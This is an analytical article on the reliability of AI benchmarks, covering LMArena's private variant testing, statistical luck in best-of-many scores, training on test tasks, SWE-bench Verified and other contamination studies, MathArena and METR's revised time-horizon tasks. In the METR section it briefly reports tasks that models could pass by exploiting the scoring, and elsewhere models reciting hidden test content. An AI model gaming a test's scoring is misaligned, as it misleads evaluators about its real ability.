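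A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence of its origin. Two of Nvidia's private models identified themselves as Llama models modified by Nvidia, and some of the site's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers, but most rest on many more, and LMArena did not list the count of 27 among the study's errors.

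That list appears in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had described private testing as an undisclosed policy that benefited a handful of companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests the earlier rules had left this unclear.

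LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Cohere had submitted four of the nine for the study and had never tested private variants before. Nine is also far fewer than the 43 tested for Meta.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the research after noticing that the site rarely showed one of those models to voters. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the result "quite a salty paper". Other authors were at universities and nonprofits, among them Kapoor, who had examined GPT-4's prime-number scores in 2023. LMArena has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers, which it announced in *New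 Product*.

### The best of 27 noisy scores

The amount that luck adds to a published score depends on the number of variants and the number of votes. Suppose a company submits *N* copies of the same model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each measured score is slightly too high or too low because it is based on a limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of this error.

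Let *Φ(x)* be the probability that one copy's score is less than *x* standard errors above the truth, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. The probability that all the copies stay below that level is

*Φ(x)^N*

For 27 copies, this equals one half when *Φ(x)* is about 0.975, at *x* = 1.95. The best copy therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 2.0 standard errors.

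Converting this into points requires the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
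| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which gives 2.57 standard errors for 27 copies, or 16 points with 3,000 votes. This approximation is accurate only for much larger numbers of copies and overstates the gain here. LMArena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, so the two sides largely agree on how much luck can raise a score. A 13-point gain would make a model with a true win rate of 50% against some opponent appear to have a win rate of 52%.

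"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the live site. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the scores did not indicate any difference in quality, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped.

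That is true, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable, since with margins of that size two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues' point was that a company allowed to keep the higher score gains from the noise, even if the copies are equally good. With two copies, it would gain about 6 points on average.

### Better variants and luckier ones

Most of the argument was about variants whose true scores differ, as those of real variants do. Singh and colleagues simulated such variants and found much larger gains than with identical ones. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that these figures had nothing to do with the Arena, because they depended on the spread of scores the researchers had chosen.

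An example shows that the objection is fair. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which adds a sampling error of about 6.3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. On average, the best of 27 variants will score 42 points above the mean. About 38 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the chosen variant, and only 4 are luck. If the standard deviation of the true scores were 5 points instead of 20, the gain would be about 16 points, most of it luck.

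LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates the effect of choosing the best model from the effect of a lucky score. It argues that helping a company make that choice is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that luck matters less as the site collects more votes.

How quickly the advantage from luck fades depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it discards them, the advantage disappears at once. If it pools them with new votes, the 13-point advantage from testing 27 identical copies shrinks to about 6 points after 3,000 new votes and to 2.5 after 12,000. But companies advertise their scores at launch, before most of the new votes arrive.

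Fresh votes don't remove the other 38 points. A second live test suggests that such differences exist. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not just noise, though one pair can't show how large such gaps usually are.

Suppose company A tests 27 variants that average 1300 and publishes the one with the highest score, while company B submits only one variant, and its variants would average 1320. On average, A's published model scores 1342, with a true score of about 1338, and B's scores 1320. The ranking correctly shows which of the two released models visitors will prefer. But it would be wrong to conclude that A generally makes more appealing models, since B's variants would average 20 points higher.

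If voters prefer the chosen variant because its answers are more accurate, people who use it elsewhere benefit too, but if they prefer it for longer answers with more emoticons, the gain may be confined to the Arena and similar uses. In Maverick's case, Meta released a different variant to the public from the one voters had liked.

In its first response, LMArena emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this did not address companies testing dozens of variants and withdrawing all but the best. He wanted a footnote beside each top model listing how many variants its maker had tested and what they had scored.

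### Feedback from voters

Testing on the Arena also gives a company data. A company that runs its models on its own servers sees every prompt that visitors send them. Companies whose models ran on someone else's servers could ask LMArena for 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Submitting more variants brings in more prompts. In Singh and colleagues' own test, the proportion they received rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

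Old prompts can help a model win future votes because visitors submit some of them again. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

The site also shows some models more often than others. The study reports peak rates of 34% of a day's battles for Google and OpenAI, against 3.3% for the startup Reka. These peaks probably exaggerate the usual gap. OpenAI's peak comes from one day just after the release of GPT-4.5, when its models appeared in 34 of the 100 battles collected. Taking each company's highest day also has the same upward bias as taking the best of several noisy scores. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

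To estimate how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The training runs were the same length and differed only in how much of the data came from Arena battles. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

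| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the 112% gain in the paper's abstract), but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not improve. The model therefore seems to have learned from the extra data how to handle Arena-style prompts, which is an example of training on the test task.

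The abstract originally described this as a gain "on the arena distribution", and LMArena objected that it was not a gain on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, and no visitors voted. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation describes how existing models compare with each other, and doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would improve as much with human voters as with GPT-4o. The conference version of the abstract names ArenaHard instead of "the arena distribution".

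The authors consider their estimate conservative because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. The real advantage could therefore be larger, but a leading company's model may also have less to gain than a small model that had seen no Arena data. The size of the effect on the live leaderboard is unknown.

LMArena does not regard this kind of training as a fault. According to The Decoder, LMArena wrote on X that if testing and data help companies build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing".

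### Old models and missing links

The Bradley–Terry method can compare models that were never matched against each other, provided that they have opponents in common. Suppose an old model, A, wins 60% of its battles against B, which puts it 70 points ahead. The site then retires A, and a new model, C, beats B 64% of the time, which puts C 100 points ahead of B. The leaderboard now shows C 30 points above A, which implies that C would win 54% of battles between them, although nobody has compared the two directly.

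If the site had also retired B before C arrived, no votes would connect C to A, and any gap between their ratings would fit the votes equally well. The real Arena has far more models, so a complete break is unlikely. But as the site removes old models, comparisons between early and recent ones depend on fewer links.

Even an intact link can mislead if visitors start asking different questions. Suppose they now ask more about programming, where B is weak, and A would win 75% of battles against B on today's prompts. That would put A 191 points ahead of B and 91 ahead of C. But A no longer takes part, so there are no new votes to show this, and it stays 30 points behind C. The Arena's prompts did change substantially, with the share in English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

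Singh and colleagues simulated both problems. In one simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through changed the final ranking. They chose win rates that made this likely, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first type of task and 20% on the second. The simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much removals distorted the Arena's.

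The study counts 205 of the 243 public models as silently removed, meaning that the site had almost stopped showing them without announcing it. These models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The site's official list of retired models had only 47 names. If those 47 come from the same 243 models, at least nine of the "silent" removals were on the official list, because 205 and 47 add up to 252.

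The site had removed 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, so the rate was higher for open models but high for every type. In its response, LMArena did not dispute the count of 205, and promised to mark retired models explicitly and explain more clearly how it retires them. It rejected a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, saying that open models made up 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, since LMArena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences restrict their use.

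### The rules in late 2026

Private testing is still common and permitted. By the time LMArena published *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains the rules as of late October 2026, adopts only some of the study's recommendations.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in late October 2026 |
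|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Companies receive private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on variants per company | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Disclose how many variants a company tested | No such requirement |
| List retired models and clarify the criteria | Public list; broad criteria |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |

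The rules address the Maverick problem more directly. A company can get an early score for a model it will release within two weeks only if it confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. An earlier edition, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, also let companies choose a system prompt for a public model's test. The October text omits that option.

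To limit the effect of luck, Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes were collected before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025 LMArena promised this label only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, and set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. A model needs at least 1,000 votes for a first score. With that many votes each, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck.

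Arena explains that it now also shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, based on the margins of error. The range would have made clear that the four places between the two identical copies of Aya Vision meant little.

Scores can still change when no model has changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These votes brought longer and harder prompts, and two new biases. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a correction for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation and warned that some scores would shift slightly as it added votes from earlier months. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

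Many entries now include the reasoning effort or harness in the model's name, such as `claude-opus-5-high` and `claude-opus-5-max`, so readers can see some of the settings behind a score. The rules still don't require a company to disclose how many private variants it tried, so readers can't tell whether to adjust a score for one attempt or for 27.

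## Models trained after the test was public

Any developer can gain an advantage by training a model after a test has appeared, which is simpler than testing private variants and collecting feedback from votes, as only some companies can. MMLU dates from 2020 and GSM8K from 2021, so nearly all of the 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared were late entries to both. The older and newer models seem to have differed mainly in how much their developers had prepared them for the tests.

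The researchers drew the line between old and new models at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention such preparation around then. The makers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had mixed instruction data (requests paired with good answers) into pre-training, and the makers of StableLM 2 had rewritten some of their data to look more like question answering. The exact month matters little. The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K with the line at November 2023, by 7.4 and 15.8 with it at September 2023, and by 5.6 and 14.6 with it at January 2024.

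These leads are differences at equal computing power. The researchers estimated the power spent on training each model as

*C = 6 · P · D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and its training data had 2 trillion tokens, so *C* is 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, so *C* is 7.2 × 10²³. The analysis therefore treats the two as near equals, although one is almost nine times as large.

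The researchers retested all the models after equal practice. They also ran a control experiment in which they created an advantage themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the practice material, compared them with the originals, and then gave both groups the full practice.

| Lead at equal computing power | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
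| Newer models over older ones, after equal practice | −0.5 points | Within 1 point of zero |
| Practised copies of older models over the originals | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Practised copies over the originals, after both practise | Within 1 point of zero | Within 1 point of zero |

The control experiment reproduced a lead of about the observed size and then removed it. A model's date also seems to be a proxy for how much it was prepared for the test. Grouped by language instead of date, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving both groups equal practice removed that lead too.

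The adjustment changes rankings as well as averages. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 was clearly the best of three model families, ahead of Llama 2, while every Pythia model scored no better than chance. After practice, the three families performed about equally well for the computing power used. Across all 56 models, the average change in MMLU rank was 4.8 places, and one model moved 16.

### Whether equal practice erases real skill

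The method assumes that training a model for the test eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a newer model that had already been trained this way would stay ahead after every model received the same extra training. The control experiment supports this assumption, since the copies that had been trained for the test beforehand lost their lead.

A more serious worry is that the further training could hide a real advantage of the newer models, because it can damage a model. At first it lowered the scores of Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models, all newer models. The researchers reduced the learning rate for these models so that each training step changed them less. As a check on MMLU, they then chose the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models as they were. This moved the newer models only from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead.

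Models trained with more computing power still did better after practice. Computing power also predicted the scores better than it had before practice, explaining 99% of the variation on MMLU instead of 94%.

For MMLU, the researchers also ran a check that required no extra training. The usual test lists four lettered answers and asks the model to pick one. They instead measured which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this method, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1, so it apparently came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

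The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. If a developer gave a newer model better mathematical training, the adjustment gives the older model similar training and removes a difference that users would have noticed. The estimate is also imprecise. A separate analysis in the paper estimates that practice leaves 0.0 points of the lead unexplained, with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are still compatible with a real lead of about 6 points.

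Newer models kept part of their lead on some harder tests. It fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the most difficult problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, which has ten possible answers per question, while most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. They suggest a similar mismatch for MATH, which contains much more equation formatting than the practice problems, but did not test this explanation. Newer models may also have had a small real advantage on MATH.

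### Equal practice for reasoning models

This method's result depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. Their own method, from March 2026, uses the test's questions and a single correct answer. Changing which answer they supplied moved the score by less than 1 point.

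One pair of models shows how the adjustment works. Oat-Zero-3B is a version of a small Llama model that another team had tuned for reasoning.

| MATH500 | Published score | Score after equal practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | +39.9 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0% | 46.3% | −3.7 |
| **Gap** | **49.4 points** | **5.8 points** | **−43.6** |

The base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after a brief round of practice, which can't have taught it most of the mathematics it needed for that gain. It must already have had much of that ability but not given its answers in a form that earned credit.

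The tuned model's drop needs a different explanation. The published scores come from another team's procedure, and Wang and Heckel cut off every answer at 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a model trained to reason at length. If Oat-Zero-3B's true score is still 50%, its lead is 9.5 points instead of 5.8. The same caution applies to the average gap of 27 points that nearly disappeared in their main experiment, because the scores before practice also came from other teams' papers.

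DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the only model they name as keeping its lead. They suggest that training on a stronger model's outputs can improve reasoning in ways that a little practice on the test does not. The lead is also evidence that their method doesn't erase every real difference between models.

Two further checks support the same conclusion. The rankings of models on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed only moderately before practice, with a correlation of 0.58, but the correlation rose to 0.91 afterwards. If practice had removed skill and left mostly noise, the rankings should have agreed less after it. Wang and Heckel also gave models practice on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and the models scored almost the same on both.

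The method doesn't work well for programming, because it rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, and two correct programs can look quite different. For the best-known test of software repair, evaluators have had to look for contamination directly.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problem reports from 12 public Python projects and the code changes that fixed the problems. A model receives a report and the old code, and passes if its fix makes the code pass hidden tests. Because some problems were unfair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. It published 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

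OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's own earlier estimate, given in *SWE-bench Verified*, was 5 to 10%. If no model could solve any of those 82 problems without having seen them, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

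Faulty tests also make memorised answers more useful. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem report. A model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name, while a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the required name.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included the detail that a parameter the tests required had been added to Django, a popular web framework, "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes. A human expert on Django might know it too, so it is hard to tell contamination from ordinary expertise in this case. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix from the report and the old code.

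To look for stronger evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some original fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini recited a fix when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The evidence therefore shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how many points this added to their scores.

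OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination there too, but fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified also depends on who ran the test and when. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness and token limits and reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the earlier results. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 problems could change a score by 3.2 points at most, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller.

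### What happens to scores without the contaminated problems

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how much contamination is worth. Their method has two stages.

1. Check whether a model has seen a software project. Give it the beginnings of code snippets from the project and see whether it completes them with a particular word. The word should be rare in other projects and hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time, 8 successes in 20 attempts would happen by chance only about 4 times in 10,000.
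2. Check whether the fix for a problem was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, count the problem as contaminated.

Wu and colleagues tested this method on open models with known training data, and its accuracy was about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. They then recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified using only the problems that appeared clean. They report that the resulting drop in scores shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025.

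These figures are proportions of the original score, one for GPT-4 and one for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed. GPT-4 solved 112 of 500 problems (22.4%) but only 17 of the 132 clean ones (12.9%), a drop of 9.5 points, or 42.5% of its original score.

Part of the drop occurs because the clean problems are harder on average, not because of contamination. Problems that should take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark and about 14% of the clean problems for both models. The last column of the table removes this effect. It shows the score a model would get on the clean problems if its success rate at each level of difficulty stayed the same, minus its actual score.

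| Model and release date | All problems | Clean problems | Drop as a proportion | Drop in points | Drop in points, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
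| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Measured in points, Claude 3.7's 5.2% decline was almost as large as GPT-4's, and GPT-4o's was larger than either. The 5.2% is also the smallest drop for any 2025 model in the study, where the others lost between 8.7% and 14.7%. Points matter most when comparing two models' scores, and removing the contaminated problems widens Claude 3.7's lead over GPT-4 by only 0.2 points, from 40.8 to 41.0.

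The samples are also small. With 174 clean problems, Doubao-Seed's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so its remaining drop of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. That may be true, but the newer models may also have seen more of the supposedly clean problems. BenchChecker counts a problem as clean if the fix was missing from the project's code at the training cutoff, even if developers had added the fix earlier and then removed or rewritten it. A model could still have read such a fix in an older copy of the code, in an online discussion or in the benchmark's own files. The 2025 models, unlike GPT-4, came out after SWE-bench was released. If a model has seen the clean problems as often as the contaminated ones, removing the contaminated ones will barely change its score.

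### Why new base models can still leak whole tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four open base models on 20 benchmarks, reaches a more alarming conclusion about some recent models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If it wrote out in full another test question that wasn't in the prompt, with the answer options and correct answer, they counted that question as leaked.

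Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, including their official solutions. In one case it copied the typing error "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced less than 10%.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Tencent's model 1.3.

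BenchChecker removes contaminated problems instead of marking them wrong. The published figures for ERNIE make it possible to estimate what that would have done to its scores:

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (of six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
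| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

Removing the leaked questions from GSM8K lowers the score by about 5% of its original value, similar to Doubao-Seed's drop on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score can therefore drop only slightly under BenchChecker's method even if the model has memorised most of the test.

Neither calculation gives ERNIE's true ability. Marking leaked questions wrong assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of them on its own, which is far too harsh for school mathematics. Removing them assumes that the model hasn't seen the remaining questions, but it may well have trained on the whole test, since it can recite 80% of it and the researchers counted only exact copies as leaks. ERNIE's score on GSM8K without contamination is probably between 17 and 86%, a range too wide to rank it against its rivals.

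The two studies also tested different models on different tasks. Wu and colleagues examined leading models from 2023 to 2025, working as agents on long repairs. The leakage study examined open base models from 2026 on mostly short questions, where a model can copy a memorised answer directly. A long repair requires more than remembering the fix. Wu and colleagues found 30 problems that the top ten entries consistently failed to solve even though the fixes were in the training data. In 16 of these, the models had not found the right place in the code.

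The results for the four base models don't justify the word "accelerating", because two of the models were nearly clean and a single round of tests can't establish a trend. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also provides better evidence of a change by comparing two successive versions of one model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules from the hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in only one. In a separate probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro's instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. A model might know suitable ranges from music textbooks, so not every such case proves a leak.

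The same study tested whether success carries over to altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops suggest that the models had become too familiar with the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on either version would help separate the two explanations.

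### Questions newer than the model

Using questions written after the model was trained is a more reliable way to rule out memorised answers. For programming, LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each contest problem, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes testing models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each one. The researchers can still add a model released later to the table, but they mark its score with a warning.

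Late entries soon make up much of such a table. GPT-5 had the highest average in the 2025 paper, 91.3% over four contests held between February and May. OpenAI released it in August, so it was a late entry to all four. The warning means only that contamination was possible, and readers can't work out from it how many points to subtract.

To estimate the effect, the researchers compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest, and used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose the top 5% of human contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. A model that scores 65% on the 2025 contest should then score about 60% on the 2024 one. If it scores 75% on the 2024 contest instead, the difference in difficulty does not explain the extra 15 points.

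Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest that developers are less likely to have included in their training data. Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when developers use AIME scores to choose between versions of a model, so the excess may not come only from memorised answers.

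Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. The researchers found this for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. These were mostly easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results.

A small contest also gives an imprecise score. MathArena asks each question four times, so a 30-question contest produces 120 answers, which it treats as independent. For a model that scores 90%, this gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But four attempts at one question give little information about how the model would do on other questions. If we count only the 30 different questions, the margin is about 11 points.

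By 2026 the contests had become too easy, so MathArena retired them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements built from new research papers. ArXivMath requires exact answers, BrokenArXiv tests whether models detect that a statement they were told to prove is false, and ArXivLean requires proofs that a computer can check. ArXivMath gets a new edition each month, and each edition counts for three months. There was no July 2026 edition because the team lacked the money to produce it.

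Scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", which suggests that contamination has been limited. But in August 2026, the team changed how it chose questions to make them harder, began running each model in its developer's own coding tool without internet access, and had an AI judge mark the answers instead of a program. The judge agreed with the correct marks on 99.65% of old answers, and the choice of coding tool apparently made little difference. The harder questions are the main obstacle to comparing scores from before and after August.

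Suppose model A scores 60% on the June edition and model B scores 60% on the September edition. If the September questions are harder, B is probably the better model, but you can't tell from the two scores by how much. An evaluator can measure the difference by giving A the September questions. This is a fair test of A, which can't have seen those questions, but it is possible only while the provider still serves A.

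A continually updated test can also depend on the models it ranks. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to find and check false statements for the September and October editions of BrokenArXiv. The same model leads MathArena's overall ranking with an expected score of 80.6%. Human reviewers checked the questions, and nothing in the paper shows that GPT-6.1 Sol benefited from helping to select them, but questions a model selected might be easier or harder for it than for its rivals.

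New questions don't prevent developers from training models on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined GPQA, whose owners restricted access to the questions, and MuSR, which was then new. Others had considered both benchmarks free of contamination. Newer models led on both by about 1.5 points at equal computing power, but the lead disappeared once older and newer models had received the same training on the test task. Developers can likewise use earlier test papers to prepare a model for future MathArena questions.

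## METR's time horizons before and after January 2026

An evaluator who changes a test can keep its results comparable by testing older models on the new version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in January 2026, when it revised the tasks behind its best-known measure, the time horizon, and ran 14 models on them. Before the revision, METR's data showed the horizons of leading models doubling every 165 days since 2023. Afterwards the figure was 131 days, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 had fallen.

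### From human times to a horizon

METR reports results in human working time instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

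The calculation has three steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

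The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.6, the model should complete 70% of 15-minute tasks, 40% of two-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is *h* · (1/4)^(1/β), or about 6 minutes in this example.

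METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a model can't change another model's horizon, although it can change other models' scores on a scale that joins many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. But changing METR's tasks can change every horizon.

To measure progress, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a line on a logarithmic scale. For just two models, the slope of that line gives

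*doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)*

### What METR changed

*Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR revised its task suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Only 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks were unchanged. The edits and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. METR also replaced Vivaria, the test software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

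| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR had timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR changed the human completion time for 26 of the updated tasks. This can move a model's time horizon even if the model's results stay the same. If METR cuts a task's time from eight hours to four, a model that solves it gets credit for a shorter task.

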